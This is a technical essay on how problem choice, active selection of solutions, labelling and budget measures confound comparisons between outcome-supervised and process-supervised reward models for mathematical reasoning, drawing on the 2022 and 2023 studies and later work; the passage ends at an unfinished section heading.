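# How data curation distorts comparisons between AI oversight methods

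## What is compared when two oversight methods are compared

Overseeing an AI system means judging its outputs and acting on those judgments, either by training the system further or by choosing which outputs to use. People can do the judging, but their time is expensive, and they miss errors in difficult material. Researchers have therefore devised different oversight methods. People may grade every step of a piece of reasoning or only its conclusion, a model may do the grading for them, or two models may argue opposite sides in front of a judge. To learn which method works better, researchers compare two of them and report which one did better. Each method needs data, though, and someone has to pick the examples, label them, discard the bad ones and score the results. If those choices differ between the two methods, one may do better because of the data rather than the method itself.

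The main case comes from mathematical reasoning. A language model, the generator, writes candidate solutions to a problem. A second model, the reward model, is trained to score them, and its scores are used to pick the best candidate or to train another model. Outcome supervision trains the reward model on one label for each whole solution, right or wrong, and produces an outcome reward model (ORM). Process supervision trains it on a label for each step and produces a process reward model (PRM). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual trade-off. Outcome labels take little work to produce wherever a program can check the answer, but they do not show which step caused a failure. Process labels give denser feedback but take more work to produce.

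### One problem, labelled both ways

A man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The table shows three solutions to this problem. The first two are simple cases for comparison. A model wrote the third, which appears in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022).

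| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Outcome label | Process labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days | correct | correct, correct |
| Wrong | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 6 + 2 = 8 masks in two days | incorrect | correct, incorrect |
| Spurious | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | there are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | correct, incorrect |

When a solution's final answer is wrong, outcome labels and process labels both show that there is a mistake, but only process labels show where it is. A spurious solution reaches the correct final answer through wrong reasoning, so the outcome label marks it as correct while the process labels mark an error.

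Researchers who use process supervision must choose how many steps of each solution to label. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stopped labelling at the first incorrect step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. With this rule, both methods provide the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision adds only the position of the first error in an incorrect one. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a larger information advantage.

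The usual test of a reward model is best-of-N. The generator writes N solutions to each test problem, the reward model scores them all, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The result is the share of problems on which that answer is correct. An ORM gives each solution a single score, while a PRM scores every step, so researchers have to combine the step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the lowest. Three steps at 0.9 each come to 0.73 by multiplication and 0.9 by the minimum, so multiplication slightly penalizes long solutions.

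In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision did about equally well on final answers. Lightman and colleagues used a similar method in 2023 and found that process supervision did clearly better.

### From problems to test scores

Any such comparison passes through the same stages, and the two methods can receive different treatment at every one of them.

The problems used to compare oversight methods can differ between studies and between the two sides of a single study. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while Lightman and colleagues used the much harder MATH. In the 2022 GSM8K experiment, all 7,118 training problems had reference answers, so all of them could supply outcome labels, but the human step labels that were kept covered 530 problems.

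Next, the generator writes solutions, and the two methods may receive different numbers of solutions or solutions from different models. The 2022 ORM learned from 96 samples per problem, while the PRM learned from 1,560 solutions in total. In 2023, a single fixed generator wrote all the solutions at each model scale, so both methods received solutions from the same model.

Someone then selects which solutions to label. Under active learning, the choice depends on how much the current model is likely to learn from each example. Neither group trained its PRM on an ordinary sample. The 2022 annotators worked only on problems where the generator's majority answer was wrong, and most of the solutions shown to the 2023 annotators were wrong ones that an earlier PRM had rated highly.

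The next step is labelling. In both studies, a program labelled outcomes by comparing final answers, and people judged the steps. A program that checks answers passes every solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, while a person may overlook a subtle slip or object to something harmless, such as a blank line that one 2022 annotator marked as an error. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a full reference solution, but Lightman and colleagues showed theirs only the correct final answer, so as not to steer them towards one route. A labelling model, usually a larger one, can also replace the people, and the resulting data are called synthetic supervision.

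Human labels then go through filters that automatic labels do not. Uesato and colleagues dropped annotators who agreed too rarely with other annotators, which removed 21% of the labelled training data. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They discarded quality-control items and labels where the annotator could not complete the task. If annotators gave up more often on confusing solutions, this filter removed some of the hardest material from the process data but not from the outcome data.

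Training can differ too. In the 2023 study, the ORMs made one pass over their data and the PRMs made two, and the second pass helped PRMs when the dataset was small. The 2022 study is a more awkward case because its process-supervised model had already learned from outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues had so few human labels that they started the PRM from the finished ORM's weights and then trained it gently on the step labels. This was a sensible way to get a good PRM from 1,560 solutions, but it would tend to bring the two results closer together, and they found a near tie.

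At the last stage, testing, Lightman and colleagues tried four ways of turning the process reward model's step scores into a solution score and kept the one that did best on the test problems. Their outcome reward model had one scoring rule, the prediction at the final token. The process reward model's best and worst rules were only 0.8 percentage points apart, so the extra choice cannot have mattered much here, but it could have if the gap between the two methods had been narrow.

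### Two questions

A confounder is a difference between the two sides, other than the factor under study, that independently affects the result. If one class gets a new textbook and also the more experienced teacher, the exam results cannot show which of the two helped. Comparing the 2022 and 2023 studies involves several confounders. Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the scale of supervision. In their data, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and larger amounts of process supervision did better. This explanation is plausible, but the later study also used a stronger base model and harder problems, and its process reward model was not initialized from an outcome reward model.

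Lightman and colleagues name "two confounding factors" in their large-scale experiment. The ORM and PRM training sets differed in size and in how solutions were selected, and final-answer checking gave positive labels to solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Whether these factors count as faults depends on which of two questions the comparison is meant to answer, and papers often conflate them. The label question is which kind of label is more useful for training when all else is equal. The pipeline question is which complete pipeline works better when its builders run it as they would in practice.

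Medical statisticians drew nearly the same distinction in 1967. Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch imagined a trial, recounted in *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, that compares radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a sensitising drug. An investigator who wants to know whether the drug makes radiation work better must make the control patients wait 30 days too, so that both groups start radiotherapy on the same day. A doctor who wants to know which treatment to prescribe needs controls who start at once, since nobody would delay a cancer patient's radiotherapy for no reason. Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in clinical trials*, thought the contrast too neat, because investigators usually want both answers from one trial and the two aims conflict.

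The large-scale experiment of 2023 compared whole pipelines. Lightman and colleagues wanted the strongest model each form of supervision could produce, so they trained the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) on 100 unselected solutions per problem. This training set was about ten times the size of the one used for the process-supervised reward model (PRM) and did not overlap with it. The comparison is a fair test of which pipeline produces the better model, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the labels. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would have equalized the data but made the comparison worse, because the selection had filled that set with wrong answers, which would have put the ORM at a disadvantage.

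Their small-scale experiment takes the opposite approach. It trained several reward models on the same solutions and varied only the labels. This design isolates the effect of the labels, but a builder could not use it to decide which labels to buy. Final-answer labels cost next to nothing when a program can check the answers, and human step labels are expensive, so a team with a fixed budget would not buy equal numbers of each.

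Later work has moved towards the label question. Lee and colleagues complained that earlier evaluations in mathematics were "not fully controlled", since researchers rarely built the competing reward models on the same underlying model. Their own comparison did so, under one protocol. Among reward models that output a score without first writing a critique, the PRM beat the ORM in mathematics and roughly tied with it across a benchmark of 14 subjects. However, the source of the step labels changed along with the subject matter, since people labelled the mathematics data and a language model labelled the 14-subject data. Lee and colleagues count noisy step labels among the risks for PRMs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes baselines trained on matched data, some with outcome labels and some with rollout estimates. Rollout estimates are step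 labels obtained by completing a solution several times from a given step and counting the correct final answers.

The label question also has a theoretical answer, at least for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for what it does. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare a dataset that records the reward at every step with one that records only the total. For the second dataset, they fit a step-by-step reward function whose sums match the recorded totals, then use the estimated step rewards in any algorithm that needs them. They prove that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, provided the data cover the situations the trained model will meet. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

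The polynomial factors matter when deciding whether to do without step labels. In the bound, the error grows with the number of steps to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the number of solutions. If solutions get ten times longer, keeping the bound the same takes a thousand times as many solutions, other things equal. Because the bound is a guarantee rather than a forecast, the number needed in practice may be far lower. The proof also assumes that the total is the sum of the rewards a step-by-step record would show. Spurious solutions violate this assumption, as in the mask problem, where the last solution has a perfect total despite a bad step.

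### The measured gap

A little notation makes it easier to say when a flaw in the data matters. Call the methods A and B. Each has a true score, which it would get in a faultless comparison, and a measured score, which is the true score plus some bias. Subtracting one measured score from the other gives:

**measured gap = true gap + (bias of A − bias of B)**

Suppose method A truly solves 70% of problems and method B 65%. A flaw that adds four points to both leaves the gap at five. If it adds four points to A alone, the gap becomes nine, and if it adds eight to B alone, B appears to win by three. The gap changes only by the difference between the two methods' biases, so even a large bias cancels out if it affects both equally.

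Chance also adds noise to both scores. More data reduces that noise but not bias, which would persist even in an infinitely large study, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* simulates a trial of iron supplements in which a systematic measurement error affects only the patients who take iron. The error raised the estimated benefit from 6.9 to 13.3, so nearly half of the apparent benefit was due to unequal bias.

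Lightman and colleagues note that their models may have seen some MATH test problems during pretraining, which would inflate every score. They expected the inflation to be similar for all methods, so comparisons between methods would still be valid. That is reasonable, since the ORM and the PRM chose from the same generator's solutions.

A grader that treats two methods equally can still bias their scores by different amounts. If it gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, whichever method it is grading, true scores of 80% and 60% become 74% and 58%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. The better method loses more points because it has more correct answers that can be marked wrong. EFSA describes the same tendency in epidemiology, where equal misclassification usually, though not always, pulls an estimated effect towards zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026),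 which treats language models as graders, warns that a correction for the grader's errors may not hold equally well for both of the models being compared.

The formula also depends on which question the true gap is meant to answer. Final-answer checking gives positive labels to spurious solutions. For the label question, these errors may count as a bias against outcome supervision, since a more careful grader could have avoided them. For the pipeline question, they are part of the method, because builders would get their outcome labels from final-answer checking. Lightman and colleagues preferred to compare against an outcome baseline with fewer of these errors, and told readers to draw their own conclusions.

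## How choosing which solutions to label favours one method

Human step labels are expensive, so Lightman and colleagues selected which solutions to label. They showed annotators "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their best PRM at the time scored highly but whose final answers failed an automatic check. Labelling solutions with glaring errors does little to improve a good PRM, because it already scores them low. Unless the check was wrong, the PRM had mis-scored at least one step in every convincing wrong-answer solution, so the labels would correct at least one scoring error in each.

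The collection ran for ten rounds. The generator wrote N solutions to each problem, the PRM scored them, and annotators labelled the K highest-scoring wrong ones. Those labels then helped to retrain the PRM. The team sometimes applied K to each problem and sometimes to the whole dataset, in which case some problems could have more solutions labelled than others. The team never compared these choices at full scale because it would have cost too much.

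Lightman and colleagues released their 75,000 labelled solutions, which cover 12,000 problems, as PRM800K. They report that only 14.2% of the solutions reach the right answer, but 73.1% of the steps are correct. This mix suits step labels, because even a failed solution contains many correct steps. It is lopsided for outcome labels, with about 10,650 right solutions and 64,350 wrong ones, so a reward model could classify about 86% of the solutions correctly by rejecting all of them.

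The ORM learned from its own, larger set of unselected solutions. The table shows scores for both reward models and for majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Each method chose among 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH and 100 on the exams.

| Test | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
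| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

On MATH, the PRM beat the ORM by 5.8 points, or 29 problems. The ORM beat a simple vote, which uses no reward model, by only 14 problems, and it did worse than the vote on the three AP exams (American school exams for university credit), which were outside its training material. Those exams are short, and the calculus gap between the two reward models is only eight questions, but the ORM that did worse than the vote was the strongest the team could build.

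The PRM's lead also widened as N grew, as one would expect from how solutions were chosen for labelling, even if the PRM's labels had no advantage. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring solution, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one that is both wrong and highly rated. The PRM was trained on such solutions over ten rounds, while the ORM's training data included them only as often as they turn up in ordinary samples. Lightman and colleagues take the widening gap as a sign that the PRM is better at searching through many solutions, which describes the result accurately but doesn't show whether the labels or the selection caused it. The breakdown by difficulty has the same ambiguity. On easy problems, the ORM gave wrong solutions high scores and the PRM did not.

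PRM800K contained too many wrong answers to be used alone to train the ORM. The team tried mixing in uniform samples, but the ORM did not improve. This is some evidence that a lack of hard examples was not what held the ORM back, but it is limited because those examples were selected to target the PRM's weaknesses. The experiment did not include an ORM trained over ten rounds on convincing wrong answers selected using its own scores.

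### What selection does to the odds

PRM800K is a poor training set for an ORM mainly because its wrong solutions were chosen for being convincing. Bayes' rule shows that the proportion of wrong solutions is mostly harmless.

Let x stand for everything a reward model can see in a solution. Among the solutions that survive selection, the chance that one with features x is correct is

**P(correct | x, kept) = P(kept | correct, x) × P(correct | x) / P(kept | x)**

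The same formula holds with "wrong" in place of "correct". Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominator and leaves a statement about odds:

**odds of correct after selection = odds before × (keep rate of correct solutions / keep rate of wrong solutions)**

where both keep rates are those for solutions with features x. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, use this identity in logarithms to correct statistical models fitted to deliberately unbalanced samples. If the keep rates depend only on whether a solution is correct, the ratio is one constant. Every solution's log-odds then shift by the same amount, and the ranking stays as it was. Best-of-N uses nothing except the ranking. But the identity also holds when the ratio varies with x, and then the ranking can change.

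In an example with invented numbers, a generator writes 1,000 polished solutions, of which 600 are correct, and 1,000 plain ones, of which 300 are correct. Polished solutions are therefore more likely to be correct. The team keeps 50% of the wrong polished solutions, because they are convincing, but only 5% of each of the other groups (correct polished, correct plain and wrong plain).

| | Polished | Plain |
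|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 600 correct, 400 wrong: 60% correct | 300 correct, 700 wrong: 30% correct |
| Keeping 50% of wrong polished, 5% of wrong plain | 30 correct, 200 wrong: 13% correct | 15 correct, 35 wrong: 30% correct |
| Keeping 50% of all wrong solutions | 30 correct, 200 wrong: 13% correct | 15 correct, 350 wrong: 4% correct |

In the middle row, polished solutions are less likely to be correct than plain ones, so an ORM trained on that set would learn to score plain solutions higher. In the last row, wrong answers make up even more of the set, yet polished solutions are still more likely to be correct. Before selection, the odds of being correct were 1.5 for polished solutions and 0.43 for plain ones, a ratio of 3.5. The order reverses once the team keeps wrong polished solutions at more than 3.5 times the rate of wrong plain ones, which here means keeping more than 17.5%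 of the wrong polished solutions.

The 2023 rule resembles the middle row, since wrong solutions with higher PRM scores were more likely to reach the annotators. The better an ORM can check mathematics, the less this rule would have misled it. If a model could tell for certain from the text whether a solution is right, its odds that the solution is right would be zero or infinite, and multiplying them by a keep-rate ratio would change nothing. Selection distorts only the judgments the model is unsure of, where it may rely on how polished the solution looks.

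The distortion is probably milder for a PRM, partly because one step is easier to check than a whole argument. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising sound steps was simpler even for their ORM than computing the answer internally. The labels also help, because a convincing wrong solution gives an ORM a single negative example that links all its polish with failure, while it gives a PRM a series of polished steps marked correct and then one marked incorrect. The same choice of solutions can therefore bias the two methods unequally, helping one and harming the other.

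A constant ratio is not a complete safeguard either. Fithian and Hastie give a hypothetical example in which eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. They fit a model that assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone. In the full population, the at-risk group dominates the fit, and oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4. When they instead sample equal numbers of sick and healthy people, at rates that depend only on whether they are sick, the fitted factor is 0.44 and oatmeal appears protective. The model was too simple to fit both groups, and the sampling changed which one it fit best. Large language models are far more flexible, but a reward model trained on limited data still has to fit some cases less well to fit others better.

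When the keep rates are known, subtracting the logarithm of their ratio from the model's log-odds undoes the shift. This correction fails when a keep rate is zero. For example, a rule that selects only wrong answers leaves no correct solutions to reweight, so any correct ones have to come from elsewhere. Adding uniform samples, as Lightman and colleagues did for the ORM, brings the keep rates closer together, which reduces the distortion.

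### The rule of 2022

Uesato and colleagues also had their annotators label only hard cases, but they selected problems instead of solutions and did not use a reward model to pick convincing solutions. They collected step labels on three solutions to each problem where the generator's majority answer was wrong, and had 9,856 labels after cleaning.

The rule still has a side effect. It kept only problems whose most common answer was wrong, so it excluded every correct solution that agreed with the majority. A reward model receives one solution at a time, without vote counts. But if common answers tend to come from familiar-looking approaches, training on this set could teach it to give those approaches lower scores.

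Two other choices would have limited that tendency. First, the PRM started from the ORM's weights and was then trained at only a twentieth of the learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning, so it would have kept most of what the ORM had learned from ordinary samples. Second, the test favoured common answers, because it summed the reward model's scores over all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the largest total.

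With the same generator, the PRM left 14.1% of final answers wrong and the ORM 14.8%, a difference of about nine problems in a test set of 1,319. Among solutions with correct answers, annotators found faulty reasoning in 3.5% of those the PRM chose and 4.4% of those the ORM chose, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. The PRM and ORM started from the same weights, which may explain much of the similarity.

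Selection may also have affected one of the 2022 study's more surprising findings. The ORM's ratings of individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues measured this on 162 validation solutions gathered by the same procedure as the training set. If that procedure included the restriction to problems with a wrong majority answer, as their description suggests, the sample contained a high proportion of failed solutions. In a failed solution, the sound opening steps have the process label "correct" and the outcome label "incorrect", so an ORM that rates a sound step as correct will agree with the process labels. An ordinary sample would contain fewer such steps, and the two agreement rates might be closer. Uesato and colleagues also caution against generalising the finding, but their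 reason is that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer in mathematics.

### What counts as an equal budget

One could try to remove these difficulties by giving both methods the same budget and using it in whatever way suits each, but the two studies look very different depending on the unit in which the budget is measured. The ORM figures below are estimates, based for 2022 on an assumed 96 solutions to each of the 7,118 training problems, and for 2023 on an assumed ORM set exactly ten times the size of the PRM's.

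| | PRM, 2022 | ORM, 2022 | PRM, 2023 | ORM, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 1,560 | about 683,000 | 75,000 | about 750,000 |
| Labels | 9,856 | about 683,000 | 800,000 | about 750,000 |
| Human judgments | one per solution | none | one per step | none |

The 2023 ORM's data contained ten times as many solutions as the PRM's but about the same number of labels. Only the PRM's data required annotators' time.

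The number of labels is a poor measure of the annotators' work. The 2022 annotators marked only the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake were automatically labelled correct, and the mistake and everything after it incorrect. The 9,856 labels therefore came from 1,560 decisions, not counting the solutions that two people checked. The 2023 annotators judged each step in turn until they reached an error, so their label count is closer to a measure of their work.

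The measure that matters to whoever pays for labels is annotators' time, which depends on the subject. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, a person can declare a solution correct only after looking for its first mistake and finding none. Outcome labels then take about as long as step labels that stop at the first error, and process supervision also provides the error's location for almost no extra time. With an answer key, as in MATH, outcome labels take no human time, so there is no natural way to compare the two methods at equal labelling time. Active selection complicates the comparison further, because annotators can stop early on a wrong solution but take longer to find a convincing error than an obvious one.

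Uesato and colleagues use another measure, the amount of text a person must supply. Training a generator on final answers takes 1 to 4 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while training it to imitate written solutions takes hundreds. The outcome method therefore achieved nearly equal accuracy with far less human-supplied text.

The 2023 result stands whichever of these units is used. Lightman and colleagues estimated in small-scale experiments that active selection made each labelled solution worth 2.6 ordinary ones. At that rate, the PRM's 75,000 solutions would be equivalent to about 195,000, roughly a quarter of the ORM's supply, so the PRM would still have won with less data. However, the estimate comes from smaller models and a somewhat different selection rule, and the hundredth solution to a problem presumably improved the ORM much less than the first.

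### When outcome data can replace step data

If outcome labels are cheap, a team might buy many of them and calculate the step rewards from them. A theorem by Jia and colleagues bounds how much data this requires. Apart from the number of steps, that amount depends mainly on coverage, which is how well the data represent what the trained model will do.

The coverage coefficient compares how often the trained model will take an action in a given situation with how often the data include that action in that situation. It is the largest such ratio across all situations and actions, and the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to it. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and that a situation consists only of the step number. If the data contain each option half the time and the trained model always takes the first, the first option's ratio is 2 at every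 step, so the coefficient is 2. The same ratio for whole sequences reaches 1,024, because the sequence that always takes the first option makes up one in 1,024 of the data and all of the trained model's behaviour. Jia and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed for outcome supervision has to grow only with the coverage coefficient, as it does for process supervision. Researchers had generally supposed that it must grow with the whole-sequence ratio.

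The saving may be small for language models. When a model writes text, its situation at each point includes everything it has written so far, so the last situation contains nearly the whole solution. Jia and colleagues note, in discussing token-by-token preference training, that the smaller coefficient then essentially becomes the larger one. Outcome and process supervision still have comparable guarantees, but both are weak.

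Selection can also increase the number of labelled examples needed. In the polished-and-plain illustration, the team kept 14% of all solutions (280 of 2,000) but only 5% of the correct ones. Correct solutions are therefore 2.8 times rarer in the labelled set than in the generator's output, and a model that will mostly write correct solutions could need up to 2.8 times as many labelled examples. This makes learning less efficient but does not cause a reversal, which the theorem rules out by assuming that the learner can fit the true reward function. The theorem also assumes ordinary draws from a single source, which does not hold for PRM800K.

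The theorem applies to data collected in advance. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study models that gather their own data as they learn. They show that outcome feedback is also enough in this case if some fixed mix of data could cover everything the model might try. The number of attempts needed then grows with the cube of the number of steps. But they also construct a two-step problem, with rewards that depend on d features, where outcome feedback requires a number of attempts exponential in d, while feedback on each step requires only about d².

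Chen and colleagues also warn that a learner can get stuck if it first fits a reward model and then explores according to it. The data it collects may never correct the model's mistakes, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the plan together. The risk was milder in the ten rounds of 2023, since the generator stayed fixed and people labelled whatever the PRM selected, but the model's current errors still determined what it learned from next.

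### Selecting without looking at the answer

A more recent method, described in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), avoids the flip. Its PRM, ActPRM, is trained on labels for solutions where its predictions are uncertain. ActPRM has many output heads on one shared network, and each head gives its own probability that a step is correct. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, labels a solution if the heads' average is less than 95% confident about some step or if the heads disagree by more than a small threshold. Both tests consider only the steps up to the first predicted error.

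This rule does not use the final answer. Two solutions that the PRM cannot distinguish are equally likely to be selected, whether or not they are correct, so the keep-rate ratio is 1 and the odds of correctness do not change. The labelled set still contains a larger share of difficult solutions than the generator's output, but the selection does not make polish a sign that a solution is wrong.

Duan and colleagues tested ActPRM on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first error in a solution. With labels for half of a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched the score of a model trained on the full pool (0.673) and beat random selection with the same number of labels by 3.3 points. They then applied it to 1,061,763 new solutions, kept 563,030 for labelling, and reached 0.750, compared with 0.743 for the best earlier model of its size. Labelling the data for ActPRM took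 a fifth as many model-generated tokens as labelling the data for that earlier model.

A high score from a new dataset could come from better problems or a better labeller. To check for this, Duan and colleagues randomly drew 256,000 solutions from the selected set and 256,000 from the whole pool, had the same model label both samples, and continued training from the same checkpoint on each. The selected data gave consistently better results. The large-scale experiment of 2023 lacked this control, but Duan and colleagues' comparison covers only two ways of choosing data for a PRM and doesn't include an ORM.

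Models trained on PRM800K scored only about 0.56 on the same benchmark. The two datasets differ in size, problems, generator and selection rule as well as in the source of their labels, so the gap doesn't show that human labels are worse than QwQ-32B's. In addition, OpenAI's own PRM chose the solutions in PRM800K, while the models in this comparison come from another family.

Older research suggests that training examples chosen by one model can be less useful for training another. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, let one model choose training examples and then trained a different model on them. In one task, separating subjective from objective sentences, a recurrent neural network reached 87.6% accuracy on examples it had chosen itself, 86.7% on a random sample of the same size, and 85.8% on examples chosen by a convolutional network.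 In their tests on finding names in text, however, examples chosen by a different model did at least as well as random ones. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports a name-finding experiment in which results depended on whether BERT or ELECTRA, two language models of similar size, chose the examples.

The risk seems to shrink as the dataset grows. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) ran 72 such transfers among three language models. Examples chosen by a different model beat random ones in 40 cases, made no clear difference in 15 and did worse in 17. Leaving out the first 500 labels, when the choosing model had few labels to train on, reduced the number of worse results to 5. ActPRM's data also transferred well. Further training on them raised another group's PRM score from 0.735 to 0.760,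 though Duan and colleagues don't report training that model on an equal number of random solutions.

These experiments all moved data between models that learned the same kind of label. Training an ORM on solutions chosen by a PRM changes the kind of label as well as the model, so the successful transfers that made up most of the study by Jelenić and colleagues are weak evidence that an ORM would do well on PRM800K.

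## Using a large reward model to label data for smaller ones

Lightman and colleagues ran a second, smaller experiment to remove two confounders from their large-scale result. The ORM and the PRM had been trained on different solutions, and final-answer checking had marked solutions with faulty reasoning as correct. To remove both confounders, they needed to label the same solutions in several ways, at many dataset sizes, which would have been far too expensive with human annotators. Following earlier experiments on reward models, they instead used the finished large-scale PRM to provide the labels and trained much smaller reward models on them.

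*Let's Verify Step by Step* sampled between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. If it used all 12,000 training problems, the largest dataset held 2.4 million solutions, 32 times as many as people had labelled. The public repository for the human labels, *PRM800K*, shows one solution that took its annotator 4 minutes and 38 seconds to label. At that pace, labelling 2.4 million solutions by hand would take about 185,000 hours.

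### Models, solutions and training

The small base models resembled GPT-4 in design but took about 200 times less compute to pretrain. Like the large models, they then received extra training on mathematical text. This training consisted of six passes over about a billion tokens for the small models and two passes over 1.5 billion for the large ones. The additional half-billion tokens were data on grading critiques, which might help a model learn to judge solutions. None of the small models was trained on this material, so its absence cannot favour one over another.

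To make a generator, the team prompted a base model with a few worked examples and had it solve MATH training problems. They kept the solutions with the right final answer and trained the base model on them for one pass. This training was meant only to teach the model to write one step per line, so that a program could split a solution into steps.

The small generator then wrote the solutions for the experiment. At each dataset size, the team gave the same solutions three sets of labels and trained a separate reward model on each set:

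- step labels from the large PRM
- outcome labels from the large PRM
- outcome labels from final-answer checking

An ORM learns to predict the solution's label at every token, while a PRM makes one prediction at the end of each step. The team turned these predictions into solution scores as in the large-scale experiment.

Published material covers part of what is needed to repeat the experiment. *PRM800K* contains the human step labels, the annotators' instructions, the answer-checking program and the list of training and test problems. It also has the solutions from the large-scale test, but it lists no small-scale solutions or model weights, so a replication would have to begin by training a large PRM on the human labels.

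### From probabilities to labels

The large PRM gives each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. Annotators had used "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The labelling rule counts a step as incorrect if its negative probability is above 20%, and as correct otherwise.

Step labels stop at the first incorrect step, as they did with human annotators. For the outcome label, the large PRM counts a solution as correct only if every step passes, regardless of whether the final answer matches the reference answer. The next table applies this rule to four invented solutions of three steps each.

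| Negative probabilities | Final answer | Step labels | Outcome label, large PRM | Outcome label, final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 4% | right | correct, correct, correct | correct | correct |
| 3%, 45%, 10% | right | correct, incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| 3%, 12%, 60% | wrong | correct, correct, incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 4%, 15%, 18% | wrong | correct, correct, correct | correct | incorrect |

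The two outcome labels disagree in the second and fourth rows. The second solution is spurious, and only the large PRM marks it as incorrect. The fourth contains a mistake that the large PRM misses, so the PRM's step labels and outcome label are both wrong, while the final-answer check is correct.

Lightman and colleagues call the 20% threshold arbitrary. They set it below 50% because the large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels, and they report no results for other values. Applying the threshold to each step separately also ignores how doubt accumulates across a solution. If each of ten steps has a 15% probability of being negative, the solution passes, although the chance that all ten are sound is only about 20% if the errors are independent. A solution with one step at 25% and nine at zero fails, although its chance of being sound is 75%. The product score used in best-of-N would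 rank the second solution higher. Since the large PRM's outcome labels come from the same thresholded steps, the problem affects both step and outcome labels.

### Three reward models from the same solutions

The test was best-of-500 on the 500 held-out MATH problems. The PRM beat both ORMs at every dataset size, from 1 solution per problem to 200. Lightman and colleagues plotted these results on an axis from 25% to 60% of problems solved but did not print the individual scores. They also took the best reward model of each kind, trained on 200 solutions per problem, and varied the number of candidates it chose from. In this comparison, the ORM trained on labels from the large PRM was noticeably better than the one trained on final-answer labels.

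Each point is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, and the error bars show how much those runs varied. The error bars don't include the uncertainty from having only 500 test problems, which is a standard error of about 2.2 points for a single score near 50%. Some of that uncertainty cancels when reward models are compared on the same problems, and a lead that holds at every dataset size is unlikely to be luck.

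Active learning cannot have been the only reason for the PRM's advantage in the large-scale experiment, because here a PRM outperformed the ORMs when both learned from the same ordinary samples. This result doesn't show how much of the 5.8-point gap on MATH came from the labels, since the two experiments used different models, generators and labellers.

Lightman and colleagues describe the choice of supervision as the only difference between the three series, but their general training notes suggest that the PRMs' second training pass was another. That pass helped mainly on small datasets, so it might explain part of the PRM's lead at one solution per problem, but it doesn't explain well why the lead persists at 200.

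The team's explanation is credit assignment, which means finding the part of a solution that caused a wrong result. The annotated example in *PRM800K* shows how much work this can take. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the generator's solution has 16 steps. The third step wrongly states that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and this makes the final answer wrong. An outcome label marks all 16 steps as part of a failed solution, while step labels mark the first two as correct and the third as incorrect.

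Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. Suppose that 95% of the generator's solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Learning that another solution is wrong then provides log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits. If the first error is equally likely to be in any of 16 steps, learning its position provides log₂(16), or 4 bits. This fits the team's remark that a negative outcome label adds little on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error. However, some bits help a model more than others, and a good ORM may infer the position of many errors from outcome labels alone.

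The experiment therefore equalizes the number of solutions but not the amount of information in their labels. This is appropriate for comparing the two kinds of label, since the extra information is what process supervision offers. The curves do not compare the methods at equal labelling cost, because the experiment does not account for what either kind of label costs.

### Which outcome labels to compare against

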